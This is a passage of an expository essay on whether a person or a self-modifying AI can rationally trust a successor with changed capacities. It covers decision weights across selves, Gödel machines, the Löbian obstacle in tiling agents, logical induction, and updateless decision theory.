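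One reason to ignore the preferences of a self who never exists is that nobody is there to be disappointed. But ignoring them can also leave out useful information. If Mara's successor would rate declining at 80, she would hardly mind which life she had. Counting her opinion would raise the threshold to 0.75, while Pettigrew's method, which leaves it out, would still give 0.6.

Weights also matter when Mara is unsure whether her goals would change. If her goals survive, both selves rate the result at 100, so the treatment is worth 100*p* + 100*w*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5 she originally had to refuse, because 50 is less than 60. Now she should accept if *w* exceeds 0.2. With a weight of 0, she makes the same choice as the realistic agent, who judges everything by its present goals. With a weight of 1, she makes the same choice as the hedonistic agent.

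### Who sets the weight

If Mara counts the present as one year, expects to live another thirty, and gives every year equal weight, as might seem fair, her successor's weight is 30/31, or about 0.97. She should then accept almost any treatment that would leave her satisfied.

Pettigrew calls a similar problem the Stoic objection. Suppose you live under an oppressive government and rate your life there at 20. You could campaign for reforms that would raise this to 50, or train yourself to love the government until you rated the same life at 120. If you weight your past, present and future selves equally, the reforms are worth 50 and loving the government is worth (20 + 20 + 120) ÷ 3, or about 53. This weighting implies that you should train yourself to love the government, a conclusion Pettigrew finds monstrous.

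He suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one, perhaps because they share her memories or have similar values about the outcomes at stake. Past selves can count too, if they made sacrifices that benefit her now. Mara spent years training to make water safe, so she might give some weight to the student who gave up her evenings for it, which would strengthen the case for staying.

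The difficulty is that the more Mara discounts a successor for having different values, the closer she comes to using only her present ones. Pettigrew thinks that rationality sets few limits on *w*, so two reasonable people in Mara's position could choose 0.5 and 0.7 and reach different decisions. The present Mara also has to choose *w* without her successor, who would probably choose a higher figure.

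### Whether the two scales match

Mara rates staying as she is at 60, which means she would be indifferent between that and a gamble with a 60% chance of the outcome she rates at 100 and a 40% chance of the one she rates at 0. Her successor's ratings describe the successor's preferences among gambles in the same way. We can't tell from these ratings whether the two want the outcomes they rate at 100 equally strongly.

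If the successor's true figures on Mara's scale were twice as high, 200 and 40, the threshold of 0.6 would fall to 0.3. If they were both 20 points higher, 120 and 40, it would fall to 0.5. The threshold of 3/7 would stay the same in that case, because both of the successor's ratings would rise by the same amount. So when Mara leaves out a successor who never exists, she has to know both the zero point and the unit size of the successor's scale.

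One proposal is to score everyone's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. Pettigrew objects that someone could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a more horrible worst outcome. Another proposal is for Mara to imagine being each self and compare them directly, but Paul argues that she can't do this for a transformed self.

Pettigrew's solution is to match intervals. A patient might say that the increase in his liking for mathematics was as large as his old preference for a good job over a dull one. Two suitable comparisons of this kind would fix both the zero and the unit. But only someone who has already changed can make these comparisons from experience, so Mara would have to borrow another patient's or guess her own.

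The result can also depend on how finely Mara describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. When he divides adoption into having an introverted child and having an extroverted one, whom the parent would value differently over time, the same method makes adoption worth 0. He replies that the description must include everything any of the selves would ever care about. Mara would struggle to do this, because a much more intelligent successor may care about things Mara has never thought of.

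### Growing towards a value

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), questions the idea that a person makes a single decision between two finished selves. Someone who takes a class in classical music may not yet enjoy the music. She suspects that it has a value she can't fully appreciate, and she works at listening so that she can. Callard calls this aspiration. Some of the student's reasons are ones she already has, such as wanting a good grade, but she knows that they fall short of the reason she hopes to acquire.

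On this account, Mara could reasonably choose a life whose value she only partly understands. She might spend a year studying mathematics in the evenings and see whether it began to matter to her. She could stop if it seemed empty, and if it did come to matter, her present self would have helped to form the new value.

The clinic's treatment would give her the value without that work. It would be closer to aspiration if she had already begun to care about mathematics and wanted help to go further. Even then, a feeling of growing insight would not prove that the insight was real, since a recruit to a cult may have the same feeling.

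### The right to bind a later self

If Mara accepts, she may want to protect the water in case her successor doesn't care about it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he arranges that only his wife can revoke the document. He makes her promise not to do so even if he asks, and years later he does ask her to revoke it.

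People can usually release others from promises made to them, but Parfit thinks the wife may still be bound, because the middle-aged man is in an important sense not the person she made the promise to. Pettigrew uses the case to show that shared values are part of what connects one self to another.

The example can also support the opposite conclusion. If the older man is almost a different person, it is less obvious that the younger one is entitled to give away land that would have been the older man's. The older man might also have a good reason to change his mind, such as learning that the peasants would lose the land to a creditor, which the young socialist would have wanted to know.

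Mara therefore has the strongest case for restricting the use of what she already owns. She could give part of her savings to the water fund before the treatment and appoint a friend to refuse any request to take the money back. Her friend should make an exception if the successor offers a reason that the old Mara would have accepted, such as proof that the fund is corrupt.

A friend with authority to order the treatment reversed would need a stronger justification. The successor would be a thinking person who wanted to stay as she was, and the reversal would alter her brain against her will. The case for ordering it is stronger if she is endangering other people than if she merely prefers mathematics to pipes.

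### Radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), accepts moderate enhancement but argues against radical enhancement, which would take important abilities far beyond what humans can now achieve. He thinks much of what people value is valuable to them because they are human. Runners and spectators can appreciate the effort in a marathon because they have roughly the same limits. Someone engineered to finish it in minutes would lose much of what makes the race worth running. Similarly, a radically enhanced Mara might find her friends' conversation, and her own memories of it, too simple to care about.

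Nick Bostrom takes the other side in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He defines a posthuman as someone whose capacity for health, thought or emotion greatly exceeds what any present human could achieve without new technology. He describes a person who gains better health, then a sharper mind and richer feelings, and who at 170 is still learning and enjoys music she could not have appreciated before. Each improvement resembles something people already want. Bostrom concludes that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for some humans to become posthuman.

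These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A life can be excellent for the person living it and still be a loss by the values of the person deciding, as Mara's 100 and 0 illustrate. Bostrom's example is persuasive partly because the person keeps much of what she cared about, while Agar worries that radical enhancement would break that connection. Bostrom compares the change to growing up, but a child's parents already live the kind of life the child is growing into and can guide it there. If the treatment would leave Mara within the range of the best human mathematicians, Agar's argument gives her little reason to refuse, though she may still object to losing her interest in water.

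### Whether the successor would still be Mara

Someone who wakes with the same body and most of the same memories is, by ordinary standards, the same person. Parfit argued that whether she is the same person often matters less than how much psychological connection remains, which is a matter of degree. Bostrom thinks identity is more likely to survive if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, and if the person keeps her memories, her relationships and many of her desires.

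The answer affects the choice because Mara may care about her own survival as well as water. Zimmerman and Ullman imagine an offer to pulverise you and build a happier person from the matter. Most people would refuse, since the happiness would belong to someone else. If the treatment came close to this, Mara should not count her successor's pleasure as a benefit to herself.

A break in identity could matter to her even if her goals survived. If it led her to lower the value of enhancement with her goals intact from 100 to 80, the break-even probability would rise from 0.6 to 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. By contrast, the program that schedules blood deliveries has a utility function that scores only schedules, so its choice would depend on how good its successor's schedules were, not on whether the successor counted as the same program.

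### Why later approval can't settle it

Mara may well be glad of her choice whether she accepts the enhancement or declines it. If she accepts, her successor would rate the mathematician's life at 100 and the old one at 20. If she declines, she will still rate her current life at 60 and the mathematician's at 0. Each choice produces someone who approves of it, so the clinic's assurance that she will be glad she accepted gives her no reason to prefer either.

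In other cases, a person would regret either choice. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had. A rule that she choose only what she will later be glad of would exclude both options.

People can also come to approve of a choice that was clearly wrong. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy one she could have had. That love would give her a reason to be glad the child exists, but she can't use it now as a reason not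 to wait.

Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. A common test of a nudge is whether the person later judges it legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) object that a nudge into a transformative experience may pass this test only because the experience changed the person's values.

Mara can still learn something from treated patients if she asks why they are satisfied. One patient might say that he used to long for time with his children and now has it. His old self would have recognised that as a benefit. Another might say only that he no longer sees why he used to worry about his children. He may be just as satisfied, but his old self would probably have refused the treatment.

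## Demanding a proof that the successor is safe

Mara might insist on a proof that her goals would survive rather than rely on a probability. Nobody can write such a proof about a living brain, so the program that schedules blood deliveries is a better candidate for one.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed the proof-based program that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after. It starts with an ordinary routine for solving problems and a list of axioms, which are statements it takes for granted. They describe how its hardware carries out each instruction, what its code contains, how its surroundings may respond and what its utility function rewards. It improves itself as follows:

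1. A proof searcher generates possible rewrites, together with attempted proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

By Schmidhuber's main theorem, if the axioms are consistent, the program won't adopt the first small improvement when doing so would make it miss a better one. This is because it compares each rewrite with leaving the code as it is, which includes continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would raise the scheduling program's score from 72 to 80 a day but delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise find a planner tomorrow that scores 90 a day. Waiting would give a higher total score over the coming years, so if the axioms are true, the program won't find a proof in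 favour of the rewrite.

The program has to give up any improvement it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements, so some good rewrites may have no proof. Schmidhuber replies that people can't make much use of such rewrites either. But people often adopt unproved improvements after a successful trial, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

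Other proofs exist but take too long to find. Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions and the program that would succeed is twenty instructions long, the search may take about 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. A program that runs in one second could take about three trillion years to find. The searcher can rewrite itself to be faster, but first it has to find a proof that the rewrite would help.

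Another difficulty is that the program must trust its successor's proofs. A proof in favour of a rewrite has to cover everything the successor will do, including later rewrites it makes because of its own proofs. The program therefore has to infer "this will be useful" from "my successor will have proved this useful".

### What a parent wants to conclude

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) examined that step in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent tiles if it is content to hand control to a successor that decides in the same way, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They asked how a parent agent that acts only on proofs could approve a child that does the same.

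A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A common example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true.

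Statements and proofs are strings of symbols, and we can encode any string as a number. A theory of numbers can therefore express claims about proofs, including its own. For a theory *T* and a statement *A*, □*A* means "*T* proves *A*". This is a different statement from *A*, because it is about whether a proof exists, while *A* might be about something else, such as blood.

Suppose the new scheduling program will send out a schedule only after proving in *T* that it is safe. The old program also reasons in *T*. It can read the new program's code and prove this:

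- For every schedule, if the new program sends it, then *T* proves that it is safe.

It wants to conclude this:

- For every schedule, if the new program sends it, then it is safe.

This is a claim about all the successor's actions at once, so the old program doesn't have to predict any of them. It lacks only the step from □*A* to *A*, where *A* is the statement that a schedule is safe. Anyone who believes *T* is sound would take that step, but the old program can't.

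### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a theory *T* can prove □*A* → *A* ("if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true") only if *T* also proves *A*. The theorem holds for any *T* that includes Peano arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list.

The proof uses three facts about provability in such a theory:

- **Recording:** if *T* proves *X*, then *T* also proves □*X*, because it can describe the proof and check it.
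- **Joining:** *T* proves that if □(*X* → *Y*) and □*X*, then □*Y*, because two proofs can be put end to end.
- **Recording, proved within *T*:** *T* proves □*X* → □□*X*.

It also uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself, which a method of Gödel's lets us write in *T*. *L* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*". We now assume that *T* proves □*A* → *A*.

| Line | *T* proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
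| 1 | *L* → (□*L* → *A*) | the meaning of *L* |
| 2 | □(*L* → (□*L* → *A*)) | recording line 1 |
| 3 | □*L* → □(□*L* → *A*) | joining, from line 2 |
| 4 | □*L* → (□□*L* → □*A*) | joining again |
| 5 | □*L* → □□*L* | recording, proved within *T* |
| 6 | □*L* → □*A* | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □*L* → *A* | line 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | *L* | line 7 is what *L* means |
| 9 | □*L* | recording line 8 |
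| 10 | *A* | lines 7 and 9 |

Nothing in these ten lines depends on what *A* is about. Let *A* say that a certain schedule is safe, when in fact it would leave a hospital without blood. If *T* proved "if *T* proves that this schedule is safe, then it is", the ten lines would turn that into a proof that the schedule is safe. A theory that vouched for all its own proofs would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. (Taking *A* to be 0 = 1 gives another famous result of Gödel's, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.)

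The old scheduling program can therefore take the missing step only for schedules that it can already prove safe. It can't go through them all in advance, because there are more than 10^72 possible lists of orders for a single day. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even though both programs use the same theory and the old one has an exact description of how the new one reasons.

### Why weaker successors run out

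A program can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Let *T*+1 be *T* with the added assumption that *T*'s proofs are sound, let *T*+2 add the same assumption about *T*+1, and so on. A program that reasons in *T*+5 can approve a successor that reasons in *T*+4. After five such replacements, the current program reasons in *T* and can't approve another.

Starting with a stronger theory only delays this. The engineers could begin with a theory that justifies trusting *T*+*n* for every whole number *n*, but the first successor has to use one particular *n*, such as a million, and *n* then falls with each new successor. The infinite numbers that logicians use to rank theories don't help either, because any descending sequence of them ends after finitely many steps.

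Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, which is a problem for an agent that wants to become more intelligent. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any given height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. The general proof becomes possible if we add the assumption that Peano arithmetic is sound.

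Relaxing the test does not work either. Suppose the program accepts a schedule if it is safe, or if *T* proves that the schedule passes this same test. The definition of the test lets *T* prove that if *T* proves a schedule passes, then the schedule passes. By Löb's theorem, *T* therefore proves that every schedule passes, however dangerous it is.

### The guarded chain and the unknown counter

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a parent to approve a child without any loss of strength below a fixed level.

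In one of them, an endless chain of theories *T*0, *T*1, *T*2, ... all include the original *T*, and each has an axiom that anything provable in the next theory is true. Without further precautions, this fails. Because the theories differ only in their numbering, *T*0 can prove that raising every number by one turns a proof in *T*0 into a proof in *T*1. *T*0 would then prove its own soundness, which leads to a contradiction by Löb's theorem.

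The remedy is to put a condition on each axiom. In the theory numbered *n*, the axiom that the next theory can be trusted applies only if *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory. A short calculation confirms this for any particular number, such as 5, so every agent in the chain can approve its successor. But *T*0 can't prove that the condition holds for all numbers, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent, which *T*0 is too weak to do. So *T*0 can't raise all the numbers at once.

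The drawback is that *T*0 proves a theorem that is almost certainly false. It can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every number. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some number, which means that ZF is inconsistent. Mathematicians have found no contradiction in ZF in a century of use. The scheduling program could approve its successors indefinitely, but its reasoning would imply that the chain breaks at some unspecified point.

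The other construction uses a single theory with an extra symbol, *k*, which stands for a whole number whose value no axiom gives. One of the theory's axioms is that if *k* is more than 0 and the theory proves a statement, then the statement is true with *k* − 1 in place of *k*.

Suppose each version of the scheduling program has to prove that its actions will keep patients safe for the next *k* days. The new version, which takes over tomorrow, will have proved its actions safe for *k* days from then. By the axiom, the old version can conclude that they really are safe for *k* − 1 days from then. If the handover does no harm today, that makes *k* days in all, so the old version can approve the new one. If *k* is 0, there is nothing to prove. Both versions use the same theory, and the new one can approve its own successor in the same way.

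However, the program can't find out how long its guarantee lasts. It can't prove that *k* is more than 0, so as far as it can tell, the guarantee might cover no days. By contrast, the engineers can show from outside that the axioms hold whatever number *k* stands for, so they can read each proof with *k* set to a thousand or a billion. It is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe a theory that contains such a symbol. Neither construction is a plausible way for a real agent to think, but both show that the obstacle isn't absolute.

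### Changing what the agent has to establish

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, suggests that agents reason about which statements are assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for them. In Weaver's axioms, a true statement is always assertible, but the agent can't infer in general that an assertible statement is true, or assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, a theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem.

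The agent then needs one new rule, which lets "*A* is assertible" justify any action that *A* would justify. Suppose the scheduling program builds a helper that only proves theorems, and the helper reports that it has proved a schedule safe. Under the old rules, the program would have to check the whole proof, although it has already established that it will find no mistake. Under Weaver's rule, it can act on the report. The rule also helps if the program can show that *T* has a separate proof that each day's schedule is safe, but can't prove that all the schedules are safe. It can now conclude that this general claim is assertible, and act.

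Weaver shows that if the original theory of arithmetic is sound, the extended theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. Acting on a statement proved assertible may therefore be less reckless than it seems, even when one can't infer that the statement is true. This result is more reassuring for the engineers, who can prove it from outside the theory, than for the program.

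Letting a successor act on its own judgement remains much harder than letting it prove theorems. Weaver's solution uses an endless series of numbers in which each is one less than the last. Ordinary whole numbers would reach 0, so he adds symbols whose values the theory never specifies, which serve much the same purpose as *k*. He doubts that the problem as it stands can be solved without such devices. He mentions changing the problem so that the successor can think but not act, perhaps by restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

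Another approach is to remove one of the facts that Löb's proof needs. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) reads □ as "I know" or "I believe". He shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief break down if the agent can consider sentences about itself. He blames the principle corresponding to line 5 of the proof, that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. His two "Löb-safe" logics leave this principle out, which seems reasonable for people, who are often unsure what they believe.

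But his logics don't avoid every contradiction. They keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Even without line 5, these rules lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "I don't know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, so the sentence is true. This argument proves the sentence, so by the second rule the agent does know it.

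The contradiction doesn't arise in the same way for belief, since beliefs can be false. For the same reason, the old scheduling program couldn't infer that a schedule was safe just because its successor believed it was. A program that relies on formal proofs in a theory like *T* can't give up line 5, because line 5 follows from the way such theories encode proofs.

### Proofs that come with each change

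Amin argues that requiring proofs is becoming practical for programs that modify themselves. In her scheme, anyone, including a language model, may propose a change but must supply evidence with it. A small, reliable procedure called a gate checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the change, so nobody has to trust the proposer. The idea of an untrusted prover and a small trusted checker dates from the 1970s. Amin thinks it has become more useful because proof checkers can now handle large programs and language models can write many of the proofs.

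Her main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules are data that a program can edit. Its language puts the operation first, so (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. Someone proposes that a number in first place should mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this because it comes with a proof that everything that already worked, such as (+ 1 2), still gives the same answer. Someone else proposes doubling every numerical result. The gate rejects this because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 instead of 3, so there can be no valid proof that existing answers stay the same.

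Amin distinguishes the policy, which each change must satisfy, from the guarantee, which must hold after many changes. In this example the policy ensures the guarantee, because if no change alters the old answers, a thousand changes won't alter them either. But a policy that no change may slow the program by more than 1% wouldn't guarantee that the program stays fast, because it could take twice as long after 70 changes.

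Amin's scheme avoids much of the Löbian obstacle because the proof checker stays fixed and people decide to trust it, so the program never has to prove that its own checker is sound. The rules of a gate can change, but only with the approval of another gate one level up. The scheme works well for preserving what old programs do, but it doesn't yet cover a successor meant to pursue a goal in ways nobody has thought of. Amin lists the general theory of such systems as an open question.

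### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

In an online discussion, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, argued with Benja Fallenstein about whether Löb's theorem deserved so much attention. Steinhardt objected that although no method can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, an agent can choose to consider only changes that are easy to verify. Program analysis, the study of how to check software automatically, takes the same approach and has had great success with complicated systems.

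One of Steinhardt's examples sorts all the situations a program might meet into a few groups and checks how the program could move between them. For instance, the engineers might sort the depot's stock into three levels: empty, low (1 to 20 units) and ample (more than 20). Deliveries use at most 15 units a day, and the new planner brings a low depot back up to at least 40 units before sending anything out. A depot that starts the day with ample stock therefore ends it with at least 6 units, and one that starts low ends with at least 25. The depot can never run out, whatever schedules the planner produces. This is a complete proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

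Steinhardt also found it implausible that human reasoning runs into the obstacle. He thought people studying the obstacle should produce a concrete example, and all the examples he could think of suggested the opposite.

Fallenstein agreed that a program can verify many changes, and said that the research had started with requiring a proof for each one. The difficulty comes later in the chain. The first version might build a second, which builds a third, and so on to the millionth, whose design follows principles that the first can't understand. The first version can't sort the situations the millionth will face into groups. It can only reason that the millionth must be safe because its predecessor builds only safe successors, and so did every version before that. People use this argument to conclude that a program which accepts only proven changes will stay safe, but Löb's theorem prevents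 the program from using it about itself.

To show why ordinary reasoning wouldn't be enough, Fallenstein imagined a computer copy of Steinhardt's brain trying to become superintelligent through billions of small changes. Even careful people occasionally make mistakes, and over so many changes the mistakes would add up. The copy would eventually stop working or end up with very different values, unless it realised how much confidence it needed and refused most of the changes. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get that much confidence.

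Fallenstein conceded that ordinary human reasoning probably doesn't run into the obstacle, but thought it unlikely that some other kind of reasoning, closer to human thought, could be safe enough. Fallenstein suggested that this was the main disagreement with Steinhardt, who more or less accepted that description. Another participant pointed out that an agent could avoid formal logic by running its successor in a simulation, as later self-improving programs have done.

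Steinhardt's case is convincing for single changes whose effects the agent can describe. Engineers who replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, for example, only need to prove that both always return the same list. Fallenstein's case is convincing for a chain in which each version has to approve successors that will approve others, because the usual verification methods apply to a particular program and don't obviously extend to unknown ones. But nobody in the discussion showed that a real agent would need such a chain of proofs. Fallenstein could only offer simplified models that run into the obstacle, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI. The claim about billions of changes was also a prediction, though a reasonable one.

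### Whether the proof is about the right thing

Even a flawless proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem takes the utility function as given, so a proof about the scheduling program's scores could have been correct on the morning when the depot was half empty. Amin's interpreter has the same limitation, because a proof that the old answers stay the same also means that any wrong ones stay wrong.

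The axioms about the world can also be false. The proof about the depot assumes that deliveries never use more than 15 units a day. After a train crash they might use 30, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the blood won't run out. Engineers can look for such gaps without understanding the proof, as long as they know what they want. They write down the exact property they have proved and try to imagine a disaster that satisfies it.

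This is harder still for goals that people have never defined. Fallenstein gave the example of a distant descendant of today's AI that must avoid running simulations that happen to contain suffering beings. Proving that it will avoid them requires a definition of suffering precise enough for a computer to check.

Mara's request has this problem before anyone starts on the proof, because she can't say which states of her brain amount to caring about clean water. The clinic could perhaps prove that the device delivering the treatment never exceeds a maximum dose. She should welcome that proof, since an overdose is one way the treatment could go wrong. But unless she knows what the maximum dose would do to her goals, she still has to estimate *p*.

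## Trusting a successor on probabilities instead of proofs

Mara doesn't need a proof, because she will accept the treatment if *p* is above 0.6. The scheduling program could also relax its standard and accept a new version once it is, say, 99% sure that the new version's schedules are safe. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which stopped the program from trusting its successor's proofs, fails for agents that reason this way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation.

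### Why Löb's argument breaks down

Löb's proof relies on the fact that if a theory proves a statement, it also proves that it proves that statement. Only an approximate version of this holds for probabilities. If the program gives a statement a probability of at least 99%, it can be almost certain that this probability is at least 98.9%, or at least 98.99%, but not that it is at least 99%. Löb's argument ends by substituting its conclusion back into its starting point, and this small loss means the two no longer match.

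A simple example shows that Löb's theorem itself, and not just its usual proof, fails for probabilities. The program gives the statement "0 = 1 is false" a probability of 1, and it can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. It can therefore prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 99%. An if-statement with a false condition is true, so the program can also prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 99%, then 0 = 1". If the theorem held, the program could then prove that 0 = 1, which it can also disprove.

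The program may therefore believe that whatever it considers very probable is usually true. But it could avoid Löb's theorem and still have absurd beliefs about its successor, so it also needs a positive reason to trust the successor.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

To judge a successor that reasons as it does, an agent needs sensible beliefs about its own probabilities. Self-reference makes this difficult. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then state a version of "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a way round this by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) A language can contain its own probability function *P* if the agent's knowledge of *P* is very slightly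 imprecise:

if *a* < *P*(A) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(A) < *b*") = 1

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, tests the rule on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the agent assigned the sentence 20%, it would be certain that the probability was below 30%, and so certain that the sentence was true. If it assigned 40%, it would be certain that the sentence was false. The probability must therefore be exactly 30%. The agent avoids a contradiction because it can't tell that the figure is exact. It is sure that the figure lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but thinks there is about a 30% chance that it is slightly under 30% and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

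The agent can't be certain that it follows this rule in every case, though. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that giving that claim a probability of 1 would lead to a contradiction. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to compute them. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* looks for suitable probabilities that a formula can define. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet used the result to design an agent that modifies itself.

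### Trusting what one will believe later

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a computable method. It studied reasoners that haven't had time to work out everything that follows from what they know. The 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, for example, but someone who hasn't calculated it might sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7.

"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm that treats each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. Each day the algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the reasoner kept pricing shares at 60 cents for a kind of sentence that is true only 10% of the time, a trader could keep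 selling them at a profit. Mistakes that follow a simple enough pattern therefore fade.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. Its probability today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Roughly, it also satisfies this condition:

probability now of A, given that its later probability will be above *p* ≥ *p*

So even if the reasoner now doubts a conjecture, it will give the conjecture a probability of at least 95% if it supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure. This closely resembles total trust, the condition under which Mara should let an expert's probabilities guide her decisions. The reasoner can still disagree with its later self about paradoxes. For example, a sentence might state that the reasoner will later give that same sentence a probability below 50%. If the reasoner supposes that the later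 probability will be 50% or more, it correctly concludes that the sentence is false.

The reasoner also learns to trust theories it can't prove consistent. If it uses Peano arithmetic, it becomes confident that no proof below a given length leads to a contradiction, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. But it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

These results hold only as time goes to infinity, and they give little indication of how long a real system would have to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical, and it doesn't choose actions. The results also cover only a reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm. That is like Mara spending ten more years thinking about filters, but her treatment would change how she thinks.

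### Same goals, another way of deciding

An agent may trust its successor's beliefs and share its goals but still want it to make decisions differently. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. Anything the action can't influence, such as a past event, counts as fixed.

In Newcomb's problem, Mara sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right about 99% of the people who take only the closed box and 99% of those who take both. Under causal decision theory, she should take both, because her choice can't change what is in the closed box and the open one adds $1,000.

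Suppose instead that the predictor will examine her tomorrow, and that she can decide today what kind of person it will find:

- A one-boxer, who takes only the closed box, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- A two-boxer, who takes both, expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Becoming a one-boxer today causes the predictor to fill the box tomorrow, so causal decision theory itself recommends the change. Mara would gain $979,000 on average without changing her goals, and she would still gain on average with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if the predictor had examined her yesterday, causal decision theory would give her no reason to change. Her ideal successor would therefore take one box from predictors that examine her after the change and two from those that examined her before it.

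An agent that uses causal decision theory therefore doesn't tile, since it would replace its own way of deciding. Evidential decision theory avoids this particular problem because it recommends the action that would be the best news, and taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the large prize.

An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would want to switch to a different theory before facing counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, you receive $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once you know the coin landed heads, though, paying just costs you $10, so under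 either theory you would refuse, even though before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays.

The scheduling program could face the same problem. Suppose an epidemic will happen only once, and is equally likely to strike its hospitals or a neighbouring group's. The neighbour's program can read the scheduling program's code. If the scheduling program's hospitals are struck, the neighbour's program will send them 100 units of blood, but only if the scheduling program would have sent 10 units if the neighbour's had been struck. Once the neighbour's hospitals are struck, sending the 10 units doesn't benefit the scheduling program's hospitals. Yet before the epidemic, the scheduling program would choose a successor that sends them.

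### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 to remove this wish for a different successor. An agent following it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. It judges actions by its prior, the probabilities it had at that point.

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one of these actions at a time:

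action after observation *o* = the action *a* with the highest expected utility, given that the policy responds to *o* with *a*

In counterfactual mugging, *o* is the request for $10. Heads and tails are equally likely under the prior, so UDT 1.0 calculates an expected value of $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, and it pays.

UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, and ask again. It knows which round it is in. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its prior gives an 80% chance that it presses red in the other round, red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2. The same reasoning applies in both rounds, so the agent presses red twice and gets $5 instead of $10.

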